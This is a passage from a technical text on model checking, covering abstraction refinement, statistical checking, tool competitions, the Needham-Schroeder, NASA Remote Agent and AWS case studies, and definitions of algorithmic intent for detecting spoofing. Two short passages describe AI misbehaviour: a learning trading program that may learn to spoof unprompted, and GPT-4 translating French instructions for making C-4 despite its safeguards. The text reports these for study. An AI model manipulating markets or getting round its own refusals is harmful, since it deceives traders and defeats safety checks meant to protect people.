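Skipping states can change how many steps pass before something happens, so engineers normally use this method only for formulas without the "next" operator X. It suits communication protocols and other systems whose processes mostly run independently. Burch and colleagues point out that it doesn't help with circuits whose components all change state on the same clock tick, since their steps aren't interleaved.

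### Abstraction and refinement

Abstraction groups many states into one. Suppose the order program may hold up to a million purchases instead of two, and the engineer wants to prove that `held` never exceeds this limit. A first abstract model might record only the program's location and whether `held` is above the limit, which gives eight abstract states. One abstract state has a step to another whenever some real state in the first group has a step to some real state in the second. The abstract model therefore includes every real run, but it may also include runs that the program cannot perform.

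The checker returns this counterexample:

(idle, within limit) → (resting, within limit) → (filled, above limit).

It then tries to reproduce the run in the detailed model. There, held starts at 0 and a single fill raises it to 1, so the counterexample is false. The counterexample arose because the group (resting, within limit) includes a state where held is exactly one million, and a fill from that state would break the limit.

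To remove the false counterexample, the tool splits "within limit" into "below limit" and "at limit", which gives twelve abstract states. The guard now allows the program to place an order only from (idle, below limit). A fill can raise held to the limit but not above it. The checker finds no counterexample. Because the abstract model includes every real run, the requirement also holds in the detailed model.

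Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement automates this loop of checking, testing the counterexample and splitting groups. Its success depends on finding a useful split. If the tool had only separated held = 0 from the other values, it would have removed the counterexample with one fill but left a counterexample with two fills. It could continue like this for a million rounds. For programs with unbounded variables, the loop may never end.

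This kind of abstraction works only for requirements on all paths, such as LTL formulas. A formula like AG EF idle might hold in the abstract model just because that model includes a step that the real program cannot take.

### Statistical model checking

If the model is a Markov chain, the checker can estimate a probability by simulating many runs and counting how many satisfy the property. Let ε be the largest acceptable error and δ the acceptable risk of exceeding it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, shows that N independent runs are enough if

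N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so 18,445 runs are enough. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes about 1.84 million runs. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, although larger models may take longer to simulate. Each run has to end with a clear answer, so the method works best for properties with a deadline.

In the previous section's Markov chain, the probability that another trader accepts the order before the program withdraws it was 0.82. Sampling with an error of at most 0.01 would be enough to confirm that this probability is at least 0.8. If the true probability were exactly 0.8, no fixed number of runs could reliably determine whether the bound holds.

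Sampling, like testing, is also likely to miss rare events. If a program spoofs in one run in a million, 18,445 runs would probably give an estimate of 0. That estimate is within the guaranteed error, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs to know whether the program ever spoofs. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the engineer would need about three million runs.

In an MDP, the engineer has to fix a policy before sampling. Choosing actions at random gives the probability under a random policy, which may be far from the maximum or minimum over all policies.

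### What current tools can handle

Researchers compare their tools in regular competitions. The organisers choose the tasks and may remove easy ones, so the results do not show how often the tools would succeed in ordinary engineering work. In *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)*, Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025) left out tasks that every entrant had solved within ten seconds. Each tool had an hour, 16 processor cores and 120 gigabytes of memory per task.

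The checker rIC3, which is built around IC3, solved 274 of the 330 safety tasks on models described bit by bit, proving the property in 175 and finding a counterexample in 99. For liveness, nuXmv solved 220 of 264 tasks. Models with arrays were harder, and the best tool, Pono, solved 165 of 310. Together, the tools left unsolved 86 of the 594 bit-level tasks and 171 of the 640 tasks on models described with whole numbers and arrays.

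A checker can also contain bugs, so a "yes" answer needs evidence too. For bit-level safety properties, Preiner and colleagues required each competing tool to supply a certificate that a separate program could verify. A condition that passes ordinary induction, like the stronger one about held, can serve as a certificate. That program rejected 9 of 992 certificates. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues found in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* that verifying certificates added very little work.

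*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes a software verification competition with 36,402 tasks on C programs. Each run had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory. A correct proof earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 32. Ultimate Automizer, which uses a form of abstraction refinement, won the overall ranking, according to the ULTIMATE developers' *Awards* page. In the category for checking whether a program can reach forbidden points, SV-COMP (2026) ranked CPAchecker first and ESBMC-kind, which uses k-induction, second.

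A third competition uses Petri nets, models of concurrent systems in which tokens move between places. *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,953 versions of 147 models. Together, the tools computed 79% of the requested answers. The established tool Tapaal had no wrong answers among the 182,819 that counted towards its reliability score, while a new tool, petrivet, had 46 among 1,867.

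### Choosing a method

Engineers often combine these methods, for example by using bounded model checking to find shallow errors before attempting a proof with IC3.

| Situation | Method to try | Meaning of "no error found" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A circuit or protocol with a regular structure | Binary decision diagrams | The property holds | The diagrams may outgrow memory |
| A new design that probably contains errors | Bounded model checking | No error within k steps | It misses later errors |
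| An invariant that needs a proof | k-induction or IC3 | The invariant holds | The proof may need a very large k or too many exclusions |
| Many processes that seldom interact | Partial-order reduction | The property holds, if the formula doesn't use X | It saves little when processes share data |
| A program with large numerical variables | Abstraction and refinement | The property holds, if it concerns all paths | Refinement may take too long or never end |
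| A probability in a very large Markov chain | Statistical model checking | An estimate with a stated error and confidence | It can easily miss rare events |

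## Interpreting the result

A model checker analyses a model of the system, so the engineer still has to work out what the result means for the real system. A counterexample may come from a fault in the system, the model or the property. A passing result may come from a check that could never have failed. A run that runs out of memory can still support a limited claim.

### After a counterexample

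Two questions locate the fault:

1. Can the real system behave as the counterexample does?
2. If it can, is that behaviour actually unacceptable?

If the real system can't behave as the counterexample shows, the model is wrong. If it can and the behaviour is unacceptable, the system is wrong. If it can and the behaviour is acceptable, the property is wrong. We have already seen an example of each in variants of the order program.

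| Fault | Example | What to change | What to check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | s0 s2: the program places an order that it plans to cancel | The program, and the model to match | Every property |
| Model | s0 s1 s4 s3: a trader accepts a withdrawn order, which the exchange never allows | The model | Every property |
| Property | s0 s1 s2: the program changes its mind about an honest order, which is lawful | The formula | That property only |

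The entries in the last column differ because, as Baier and Katoen explain, correcting the model can invalidate earlier results, while a new formula leaves the model unchanged, so results for the other properties still hold.

To answer question 1, the engineer steps through the run in a simulator and then tries to make the real system follow it. For the path s0 s2 s3, this could mean connecting the program to a test exchange where the engineer also controls the other trader, and having that trader accept the order before the program withdraws it. Running the system many times may never produce the right sequence of events, so it is better to force it, for example by pausing one process at the critical point.

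A failed replay doesn't prove that the counterexample is false, since the engineer may not have reproduced the timing. The engineer should look for a step in the run that the code or the environment rules out. Until they find one, it is safer to treat the counterexample as real.

Repairing the model after a false alarm can accidentally remove real behaviour. Suppose the model wrongly lets the exchange fill an order after confirming its cancellation. The engineer should remove only those fills. Removing every fill that follows a cancellation *request* would also eliminate the false alarm, but it would remove the real race between a fill and a cancellation. Checking all the properties again wouldn't reveal this mistake, because missing behaviour can only make a violated property appear to hold. Merz recommends using the checker for "sanity checks" that certain runs are still possible. Here,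 the engineer would check that a fill can still arrive while a cancellation request is pending.

Faults in requirements are also common. Baier and Katoen report that 55% of the informal requirements for part of ISDN, a digital telephone standard, turned out to be inconsistent when engineers formalised them.

### After a "yes"

The quickest test is to check the formula "false", which should fail in any sensible model. Havelund, Pecheur and colleagues (2000) explain how this formula can pass in SMV, where an engineer may describe the initial states by listing constraints. If two constraints contradict each other, the model has no initial state, so it has no runs and every property holds. The engineer can then apply the vacuity test described earlier, which replaces the part of the formula after the arrow with "false".

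Both tests can miss a check that can never fail. Suppose the programmer has removed the step s0→s2, and the checker confirms G(order → ¬cancel_planned), another way to write the ban on spoofing, but the engineer has mistakenly defined the label cancel_planned so that it can be true only while the program is idle. The formula now holds whatever the program does. The vacuity test does not detect the error, because G(order → false) fails as it should.

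The engineer can expose the mistake by planting a fault, which here means putting the step s0→s2 back into the model and running the check again. If the checker still reports that the ban holds, something is wrong with the label, the formula or the setup of the check. Catching one planted fault is only evidence that the check would catch similar faults, so it helps to plant several kinds, including faults in how the program reacts to the exchange.

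The engineer should also drop each assumption in turn. If the property still holds, the result doesn't depend on that assumption. If the property fails, the counterexample shows what the assumption had excluded. For example, dropping weak fairness for cancelling allows the order to rest for ever again, so the engineer knows to check that something in the code guarantees a cancellation.

*Industrial Use of TLA+* describes an unchecked assumption at Intel. Engineers had formally verified some areas of a chip before writing the detailed hardware description, and only one bug in the internal design of those areas turned up in the silicon. The engineers had accepted an unfounded claim that the affected logic would never interact with certain protocols.

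Limits on the size of the model are assumptions too. Merz suggests relaxing them after a "yes", as far as memory permits, for example by adding another participant.

A certificate guards against a bug in the checker itself, which none of these tests rules out. For an invariant, a condition that passes ordinary induction can serve as the certificate. In the order program without the step s0→s2, membership in the set {s0, s1, s3, s4} is such a condition, and it certifies the ban on spoofing. The separate program that verifies the certificate doesn't depend on how the checker found the set, so it can be much simpler than the checker.

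A certificate for a liveness property can give each state a number that falls with every step until the required event happens. In the version of the order program where an order can rest for only one step, s0 gets 2, s1 and s2 get 1, and s3 and s4 get 0. Every step from s0, s1 or s2 lowers the number, so an order must eventually be filled or cancelled.

If the separate program rejects a certificate, the checker's answer may still be right, but the engineer has no independent evidence for it. If the program accepts the certificate, the property holds in the model as written, though the model itself may be wrong.

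### Stating what a "yes" covers

A "yes" covers one property of one model under stated assumptions. For the order program, an accurate statement might be:

In the five-state model, every resting order is eventually filled or cancelled, provided the program doesn't indefinitely skip the option to cancel. The model handles one order at a time and represents cancellation as a single step.

This statement sets no deadline and doesn't mention spoofing, which the model permits. It applies to the real program only if the model includes everything the program and the exchange can do that affects whether the requirement holds. Baier and Katoen advise recording the model versions, the checker's settings and the results so that others can repeat the check. A later version of the program needs a new check unless someone can show that the change doesn't affect the model.

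### After running out of memory

A counterexample found before the checker runs out of memory is as good as one from a complete search. If the checker runs out of memory without finding one, what the engineer can claim depends on how the checker searched.

If a breadth-first search examines every state within 40 steps of the start and finds no violation of an invariant, then no violation occurs within 40 steps. A depth-first search of the same number of states may not establish any such bound, because it may have followed a few very long paths and missed a violation two steps from the start. The engineer can then claim only that the visited states satisfy the invariant. A partial search for a liveness violation can at most rule out violating loops that lie entirely within the part searched.

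Some checkers save memory by accepting a small risk of missing states. In the simplest version, the checker uses each state to compute a position in a large table and marks that position with a single bit. If two states share a position, the checker treats the second as already visited and skips it, along with any states reachable only through it. With 100 million states and a table of 10 billion bits (1.25 gigabytes), at most 1% of the bits are ever marked, so a new state has at most about a 1% chance of being skipped if the positions are effectively random. A counterexample found this way is still valid, but finding no error does not prove that the system satisfies the property.

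For a Markov chain, an incomplete search can still give bounds on the probability of reaching a bad state. Suppose runs with total probability 0.02 reach a bad state within the explored part, and runs with total probability 0.05 leave the explored part before reaching one. The true probability is then between 0.02 and 0.07.

The engineer can also check a smaller model, perhaps a different one for each property. Extending a "yes" from ten copies of the order program to twenty requires an argument that any error in the larger system would also appear in the smaller one.

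### The Needham-Schroeder protocol

Gavin Lowe supplied such an argument for the Needham-Schroeder protocol, which Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978. He reported an attack on it in 1995. His 1996 paper, *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, showed how the model checker FDR finds the attack.

The core of the protocol has three messages. Each party creates a nonce, a random number for use in one run only.

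1. Alice sends Bob her name and her nonce, encrypted so that only Bob can read them.
2. Bob returns Alice's nonce with his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice returns Bob's nonce, encrypted for Bob.

Lowe modelled one honest initiator, Alice, and one honest responder, Bob, who could each take part in one run. His intruder could intercept, replay and forge messages, and use the network as an ordinary participant. It remembered everything it had seen. FDR tests whether a specification allows every trace of the modelled system, which is the condition Traces(M) ⊆ P from earlier.

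The protocol met the requirement that Alice completes a run with Bob only if Bob took part in it. It violated the corresponding requirement for Bob, that he completes a run with Alice only if she started one with him. The counterexample is the attack described earlier, in which the intruder uses Alice's messages to impersonate her to Bob. The intruder can't read Bob's reply, so it forwards the reply to Alice. She finds the nonce she expects and returns Bob's nonce to the intruder, which can then complete the run with Bob.

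This was a fault in the protocol, although researchers had published a proof that the protocol was correct. In *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol*, Meadows explains that the proof assumed that participants do not reveal secrets. The attack works because the intruder is a participant who reveals them.

Lowe's correction adds Bob's name to the encrypted part of message 2. FDR found no attack on the corrected protocol in the small system. It had found an attack on the original protocol with the same kind of intruder and the same requirements. The original protocol therefore acted like a planted fault, showing that the new result wasn't due to an intruder too weak to attack anything.

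He then proved by hand that the small system was enough. For attacks on Bob, the argument runs as follows:

1. To impersonate Alice, the intruder must return Bob's nonce, which Bob has encrypted for Alice.
2. The intruder can't decrypt Bob's message, so it must pass the message to Alice in another run and learn the nonce from her answer.
3. The message now contains Bob's name, so Alice accepts it only in a run that she started with Bob.
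4. In that case Bob is right that Alice wanted to talk to him, so the intruder hasn't broken the requirement.

This argument holds for any number of other users and runs. It removes the doubt that Merz's smaller check left about overlapping runs, but only under Lowe's assumptions that secret keys stay secret and that the intruder can't alter a message it can't decrypt. Lowe warns that the proof doesn't apply with cipher block chaining, a way of encrypting long messages block by block, because an intruder may then be able to split an encrypted message into usable parts.

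Lowe also left out four messages in which Alice and Bob obtain each other's public keys from a server. Meadows included them and used a different tool, the NRL Protocol Analyzer, which searches backwards from an insecure state and allows any number of runs. She also dropped the assumption that participants can tell a name from a nonce. This produced new attacks on the original protocol. In one of them, the intruder pretends to be Alice and starts a run with Bob. It intercepts Bob's reply and sends it to Alice as the first message of a new run. Alice mistakes Bob's nonce for the name of the person contacting her and asks the server for that person's public key. Her request isn't encrypted, so the intruder can read the nonce and finish the run with Bob.

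That confusion is possible because messages 1 and 2 both contain two encrypted items. Lowe's correction gives message 2 a third item, so participants who can count the items can tell the messages apart. Meadows's tool completed its search of the corrected protocol and found no attack, even when participants could not tell names from nonces. Her result independently supports Lowe's hand proof because she used a different tool and some weaker assumptions.

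One of her searches of the original protocol ran out of resources after finding Lowe's attack and one other. Both attacks were valid, but she couldn't claim to have found every attack of that kind.

Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) later proved that the corrected protocol is secure against arbitrary active attacks when it uses standard, provably secure encryption methods.

### NASA's Remote Agent

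The Remote Agent was experimental software that controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft for short periods without step-by-step commands from Earth. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe how NASA researchers checked parts of it in 1997 and again after a failure in 1999.

The 1997 check concerned the Executive, the component that ran the agent's tasks side by side. A task that needed the camera on, for example, would lock that condition so that no other task could turn the camera off. A background process called the daemon slept until something changed. It then checked whether the locked conditions still held. The researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of LISP code to a 500-line Promela model with a limited number of tasks and conditions. They then checked two requirements with SPIN:

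- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- If a locked condition stops holding, every task that relies on it eventually ends.

Modelling took about twelve person-weeks, and checking took about one week. Each search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds.

Of the five errors the researchers found, one violated the requirement about locks and three the requirement about ending tasks. The fifth, which made the program execute some code twice, was only an inefficiency. All five were also in the LISP code, so none was a false alarm. But the researchers had simplified the code informally, and they acknowledge that the model may have left out other errors.

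One of the errors needed an unlucky sequence of events:

1. The daemon sees that nothing has changed and decides to go to sleep.
2. Before it does so, a locked condition stops holding, and the system signals the change.
3. The daemon goes to sleep without noticing the signal.

The researchers suggested making the test and the wait a single indivisible operation. Modelling them that way from the start would have hidden the error, as in the example of Peterson's algorithm.

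The Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on 17 May 1999 and stopped working properly the next morning, with 70% of its objectives complete. One task had missed a signal in the same way as the daemon, and it and a second task were then left waiting for signals from each other. The fault had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing. The mission's engineers found the cause that day, and the agent completed its remaining objectives that Friday.

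The pre-flight check missed this fault because programmers wrote the faulty code after the check had ended. The NASA researchers aimed to evaluate model checking and had neither the task nor the resources to verify the whole Remote Agent. The 1997 results covered only the code they had modelled. A counterexample that reveals a real error is a good reason to search other code for the same pattern and to watch for it in new code.

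After the failure, the NASA group tried to find the fault without being told where it was. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others wrote a small model of those lines in Java, which Java PathFinder translated into Promela. SPIN then found the deadlock, and the exercise took a weekend. However, members of the group had recognised the pattern from 1997, which narrowed the search considerably. The experiment is good evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion about a small piece of code, but weaker evidence that the group could have found the fault by checking the whole Executive.

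Their Java model also shows why a counterexample needs checking. To keep the model small, they made the event counter start at 0 and wrap from 2 back to 0. Three new events could therefore look like none, which couldn't happen with the original counter. A deadlock that depended on this would have been a false alarm. The deadlock that SPIN found needed only one event between the test and the wait, so it could happen in the real program.

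### Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, began using TLA+ in 2011. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) gave an early account. The better-known version, *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, appeared in 2015.

Its main example is DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Tim Rath, who designed the mechanisms for copying data and recovering from failures, had already tested the system with lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He had also written informal proofs, which exposed several bugs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. He ran TLC on a cluster of ten machines, each with eight cores and 23 gigabytes of memory.

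A small but complicated part of the design passed, but TLC found that the wider algorithm for handling failures could lose data if failures and recovery steps interleaved with other work in the database in a particular order. The shortest counterexample had 35 steps, so a search limited to 34 would have missed it. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the bug. TLC later found two serious bugs in other algorithms, and Rath corrected all three.

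TLC then confirmed the corrected algorithms for instances of a fixed size. The engineers judged this size large enough to give high confidence that larger systems are also correct, whereas Lowe had a proof. They stated their assumptions about the environment explicitly, including that a communication channel delivers messages unless it has failed. The specifications also included events such as disk errors, server crashes, data-centre failures and actions by human operators.

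By 2015, Amazon engineers had used TLA+ on ten large systems. They reported that in every one it had either found subtle bugs or given them enough confidence to make ambitious performance improvements. They also checked planned changes against existing specifications before altering a live system. These accounts come from engineers who had used and promoted the method, and they include no comparison of similar projects with and without it. The DynamoDB bug is stronger evidence than the general claims because the account describes the other methods that had failed to find it.

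The 2015 article also describes a kind of failure that the engineers didn't know how to predict with a model. A server slows down briefly, so its clients stop waiting and send their requests again. The extra requests slow the server further. The design may contain no logical error, and every request may eventually get an answer, yet customers can't use the service. An engineer can write a limit on response time in TLA+, but AWS's disks, networks and operating systems didn't guarantee the timings needed to prove that the system would meet it.

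Use of TLA+ at Amazon Web Services (AWS) continued to grow. In slides from 2023, AWS reported that a search of its code had found more than 100 TLA+ models, including models for DynamoDB and the storage service S3. Brooker and Desai's 2025 article, *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, describes how the company's methods developed. According to *AWS's Journey to Cloud System Reliability*, an unsigned summary of the article, AWS adopted the language P in 2019 because developers found it more approachable. In P, developers describe a system as state machines that exchange messages. AWS used P when changing S3 so that a customer who reads data immediately after writing it always gets the new version.

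TLA+ and P check a design, so programmers can still introduce errors when they turn it into code. The summary reports that AWS introduced a tool called PObserve in 2023 to check whether a system's actual behaviour matches its formal model. Like runtime monitoring, PObserve covers only behaviour that has occurred.

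## Stating a prohibited intent as a checkable property

An engineer can base the label cancel_planned on the variable plan, which the order program's code sets. A trading program that learns by trial and error to make a profit has no such variable, and it may learn to spoof without being told to. To label that program's states, the engineer needs a definition of intent that applies to algorithms.

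### Ashton's definitions

In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) bases definitions of intent on mainly English criminal law, so that they have some chance of matching what a court would decide. English judges avoid explaining "intent" to juries, so Ashton works from decided cases, draft criminal codes and textbooks.

An agent directly intends a result by performing an action if four conditions hold:

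- Free agency: the agent could have chosen a different action.
- Knowledge: the agent can observe or infer the result.
- Foreseeable causality: by the agent's own estimate, the action can cause the result.
- Aim: the agent aims at the result or desires it.

An intended result doesn't have to be likely. An assassin who fires from a great distance, expecting to miss, still intends to kill. It doesn't have to happen either, because the definition concerns only the moment of action.

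Aim is the hardest condition to apply to an algorithm. The 2021 version also accepts an "implicit aim", which exists whenever the agent had an alternative that it thought less likely to cause the result. This seems far too broad for spoofing. If the order program can also stay idle, it would count as aiming to cancel every order it places, because any order might be cancelled and staying idle can't lead to a cancellation.

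The 2022 journal version replaces implicit aim with a counterfactual test. Under this test, an agent aims at a result if it would have chosen a different action had its actual choice been unable to produce that result.

This test can also flag an honest program. Suppose an order earns 1 if the market stays calm, which has probability 0.9. If the market turns, a fill would lose 20, so the program cancels the order before it is filled. The order is worth 0.9 on average. If the program couldn't cancel, the order would be worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and the program wouldn't place it. Under the test, the program therefore counts as aiming to cancel, although it places the order to have it filled and cancels only to avoid a loss.

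An agent also directly intends any intermediate result that it has to bring about on the way to its aim. Side effects come under oblique intent. An agent obliquely intends a result x if it intends some other result y by the same action and, by its own estimate at the time, at least one of these is almost certain:

- The action will cause x as well.
- If y comes about, x will too.

The 2022 version adds an exception for an agent whose aim is to prevent x. A robot surgeon may operate on a patient who will probably die in surgery but would certainly die without it. The surgeon doesn't obliquely intend the death, because its aim is the patient's survival.

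### The unreliable bomb

Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, tests the definitions on the example of a plane owner who puts a bomb on the plane to collect the insurance. The bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, and if it does, everyone on board will die.

| Result | Kind of intent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance payment | Direct | It is the owner's aim, and the bomb can bring it about |
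| Explosion | Direct | The owner can't collect the payment without it |
| Deaths | Oblique | They are almost certain if the plane explodes |

The deaths count as obliquely intended because they are almost certain once the explosion happens, even though their probability when the bomb is planted is only 0.015. Without that second alternative in the definition, a bomber could escape a finding of oblique intent by using an unreliable bomb.

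The verdicts stay the same if the bomb turns out to be a dud, because the owner didn't know this when planting it. They also stay the same if undercover police sold the owner a fake, because the owner's estimate of the chance of an explosion is still above 0, even though the real chance is 0.

In the fake bomb case, an accurate model of the plane contains no path to an explosion, so a checker would correctly confirm that nobody dies. To find the intent, the checker needs a model of what the owner believes. Likewise, a checker needs a model of a trading program's own estimates, which may differ from the engineer's model of the exchange. Some learned programs store no forecasts, only how well each action has tended to turn out, although Ashton argues that these values contain an implicit plan.

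### Intending to act later

A spoofer places an order now and cancels it later. Ashton calls an intent about one's own future conduct ulterior intent. At time t₁, an agent has ulterior intent for a result if two conditions hold:

- The agent can foresee some situation at a later time t₂ in which it would intend that result by its action.
- At t₁, the agent is already committed to taking that action if the situation arises.

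Commitment separates an intention from a plan the agent is only considering. Commitment is easier to establish for a program than for a person, because a program that has stopped learning will follow the policy it already has.

The situation at t₂ doesn't have to be likely. Applied literally, the definition therefore covers a program that places a good-faith order and withdraws it if the market turns, because from the moment the order is placed, the program is committed to cancelling it in a foreseeable situation. The CFTC doesn't treat cancelling a good-faith order as spoofing, so ulterior intent to cancel can't be enough on its own to establish spoofing.

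Courts have struggled with conditional intent too. In *Holloway v. United States*, a carjacker argued that he had not intended to kill because he would have killed the driver only if the driver refused to hand over the keys. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, but Ashton notes that other courts have found a conditional intent insufficient for some crimes. A usable definition of spoofing must specify which conditions excuse a planned cancellation.

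### Guaranteeing the outcome

Another family of definitions tests intent by whether the agent would still have a reason to act if the outcome were guaranteed. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed one in 2018, and Ashton applies it to the plane owner. Suppose the owner values the payment at 100 and going shopping instead of planting the bomb at 1, and the deaths subtract k, which is less than 99. Planting the bomb is then worth 100 − k to the owner.

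| Guaranteed without the owner's bomb | Value of going shopping |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| The payment | 101 |
| An explosion, with the payment and deaths that follow | 101 − k |
| The deaths alone | 1 − k |

If either the payment or the explosion were guaranteed, shopping would be at least as good for the owner as planting the bomb, so the owner intends to affect both. Guaranteeing the deaths would not make shopping as good, so they are a side effect. Ashton accepts this account of direct intent and adds a probability threshold, C, for oblique intent. The owner obliquely intends the deaths if their probability exceeds C, given either the bomb alone or the bomb and the intended outcome. A probabilistic model checker could compute both probabilities, but someone would still have to choose C because "almost certain" doesn't specify a threshold.

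Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) also require that an intended outcome be the best one the action could produce. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample in which a video recommender shows addictive content to keep a user watching. The recommender does best when the user falls asleep with the app running, but it can't influence whether that happens. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep.

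Ward and colleagues instead ask which outcomes explain the agent's choice, and in which circumstances. An agent intends a set of outcomes if guaranteeing all of them would make another action just as good, but guaranteeing only some of them would not. They prove that an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision causes in its own model of the world, which rules out the sleeping user.

The definition by Ward and colleagues differs from Ashton's 2022 counterfactual test, which removes an outcome and checks whether the person would still act. Suppose someone gives to charity both to help people and to impress friends, and either reason would be enough. If we take away one reason, the person still gives, so neither outcome counts as intended under the 2022 test. Both count under Ward and colleagues' definition, because keeping the money would be just as good only if both outcomes were guaranteed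 anyway.

We can apply their definition to the honest program above and to a spoofer. Suppose the spoofer's order moves the price, which earns it 5 on another trade, and a fill would cost it 20. It always withdraws in time. The verdicts, which are not from the paper, depend on the alternative we compare with:

| Alternative | Honest program intends | Spoofer intends |
|---|---|---|
| Staying idle | A fill when the market is calm | The price move |
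| Ordering and never withdrawing | A cancellation when the market turns | A cancellation every time |

Neither program intends the cancellation if the alternative is staying idle, because cancelling an order is not in itself a reason to place one, but both intend it if the alternative is never cancelling. The programs differ most clearly in what they are meant to gain from the order, although the statute refers only to an intent to cancel.

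Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test that doesn't require knowing the agent's beliefs or goals. The tester fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. For example, researchers had trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin in front of the agent, it still ran to the end. So getting the coin wasn't, by itself, the agent's reason for going there.

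The test matches the definition if the agent always acts optimally after any change and changes its behaviour only when it gains from doing so. Real systems only approximate this, and the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4." Taken naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make it. A more plausible explanation is that the extra sentence changed more than the outcome, because it also drew attention to what the text was about.

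### Labelling the intent

None of these works gives a formula for spoofing that a model checker could use. The rest of this section applies standard methods to the order program in three ways. The examples and arguments are our own unless we name a source.

The simplest way is to label states with the intent and check G ¬(order ∧ cancel_planned). The checker takes the labels as given. If the engineer leaves cancel_planned off a state where the program intends to cancel, the checker may wrongly report that the program obeys the ban. If the engineer puts it on a state where the program has no such intent, the checker may report spoofing that never happens.

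A rule for applying the label is hard to state. "The program is committed to cancelling in some foreseeable situation" covers even an honest program that withdraws when the market turns. "The program will cancel whatever happens" excludes that program, but a spoofer could evade the rule by leaving one order in a thousand on the exchange. A rule between these extremes must specify how often, or for what reasons, an honest program may cancel.

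Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts infer or impute intent to assign blame and manage risk, and that legal intent has never been simply a report of someone's mental state. On this view, a label of intent based on an agreed rule could be legitimate even if it matches nothing inside the program. The rule would still have to fit the offence. For spoofing, a rule that applies the label to every carelessly designed program would be too broad, because the CFTC doesn't consider recklessness enough.

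Leaving out the label doesn't work either. We saw earlier that without cancel_planned, no property of single traces can distinguish a program that spoofs from one that doesn't. The same is true of CTL, because s1 and s2 are then bisimilar. Two states are bisimilar if we can pair up states so that these two form a pair and every pair meets two conditions:

1. Both states have the same label.
2. Whenever one state has a step, the other has a step to a state paired with the first one's destination.

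We pair s1 with s2 and every state with itself. Without cancel_planned, s1 and s2 both have the label {order}. The steps from s1 lead to s1, s3 and s4, and those from s2 lead to s2, s3 and s4, so each step has a match and the two states are bisimilar. By a standard theorem, bisimilar states satisfy exactly the same LTL and CTL formulas. A tool that simplifies models could therefore merge s1 and s2 without changing the result of checking any such formula.

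Fixing the program's policy can make the two states distinguishable. Suppose the program always waits in s1 and withdraws in s2. Then s1 leads only to s1 and s3, and s2 only to s3 and s4, so EX cancelled holds in s2 but not in s1. But the formula means only that the program may cancel the order at the next step. An honest program might also cancel because it has just received bad news.

Some agents store their intentions explicitly, so the engineer can label those intentions directly. For other agents, the engineer has to look for evidence of intent in their behaviour.

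### Comparing runs

A spoofer places orders because they move the price. We could therefore ask whether the program would still place them if they had no effect on the price. Let m be a fact meaning "displayed orders move the price", which is either true throughout a run or false throughout it. Consider three programs that start idle and make one decision:

| Program | Trace when m is true | Trace when m is false |
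|---|---|---|
| Always orders | {m} {m, order} {m, order} … | ∅ {order} {order} … |
| Never orders | {m} {m} {m} … | ∅ ∅ ∅ … |
| Orders only if m | {m} {m, order} {m, order} … | ∅ ∅ ∅ … |

The first two programs ignore m, so moving the price can't be their reason for ordering or not ordering, but the third is suspect. Its first trace is also a trace of the program that always orders, and its second is also a trace of the program that never orders. Any set of acceptable traces that includes every trace of the first two programs therefore includes both traces of the third. So no property of single traces, and hence no LTL formula, can accept the first two programs and reject the third.

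CTL doesn't help here, because the runs with m true and those with m false start in different initial states, and a CTL formula is checked separately at each initial state. If all runs started in the same state and the first step set m, CTL could distinguish these three small programs, but it has no general way to compare two runs. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) explains that LTL, CTL and even CTL* can refer to only one path at a time.

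A property that relates several runs is called a hyperproperty. The term dates from 2008, but researchers had already studied many examples in computer security (Finkbeiner, 2025, *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*). One is the requirement that a user's secret actions have no effect on what an outsider can observe. Here, m corresponds to the secret actions, and the program's orders correspond to what the outsider observes.

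Clarkson and colleagues introduced HyperLTL, which adds names for traces to LTL. "∀π" means "for every trace π", and order_π means that order holds on trace π. For the three programs above, the requirement is

∀π ∀π′. G(order_π ↔ order_π′),

where ↔ means that both sides are true or both are false. The formula requires all runs to contain the same orders at the same times. The programs that always order and never order satisfy it, and the program that orders only if m violates it.

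A real trading program also responds to other facts, such as the current price. Let i be a fact of this kind. The program should be free to behave differently once i differs between the two runs:

∀π ∀π′. (order_π ↔ order_π′) W ¬(i_π ↔ i_π′).

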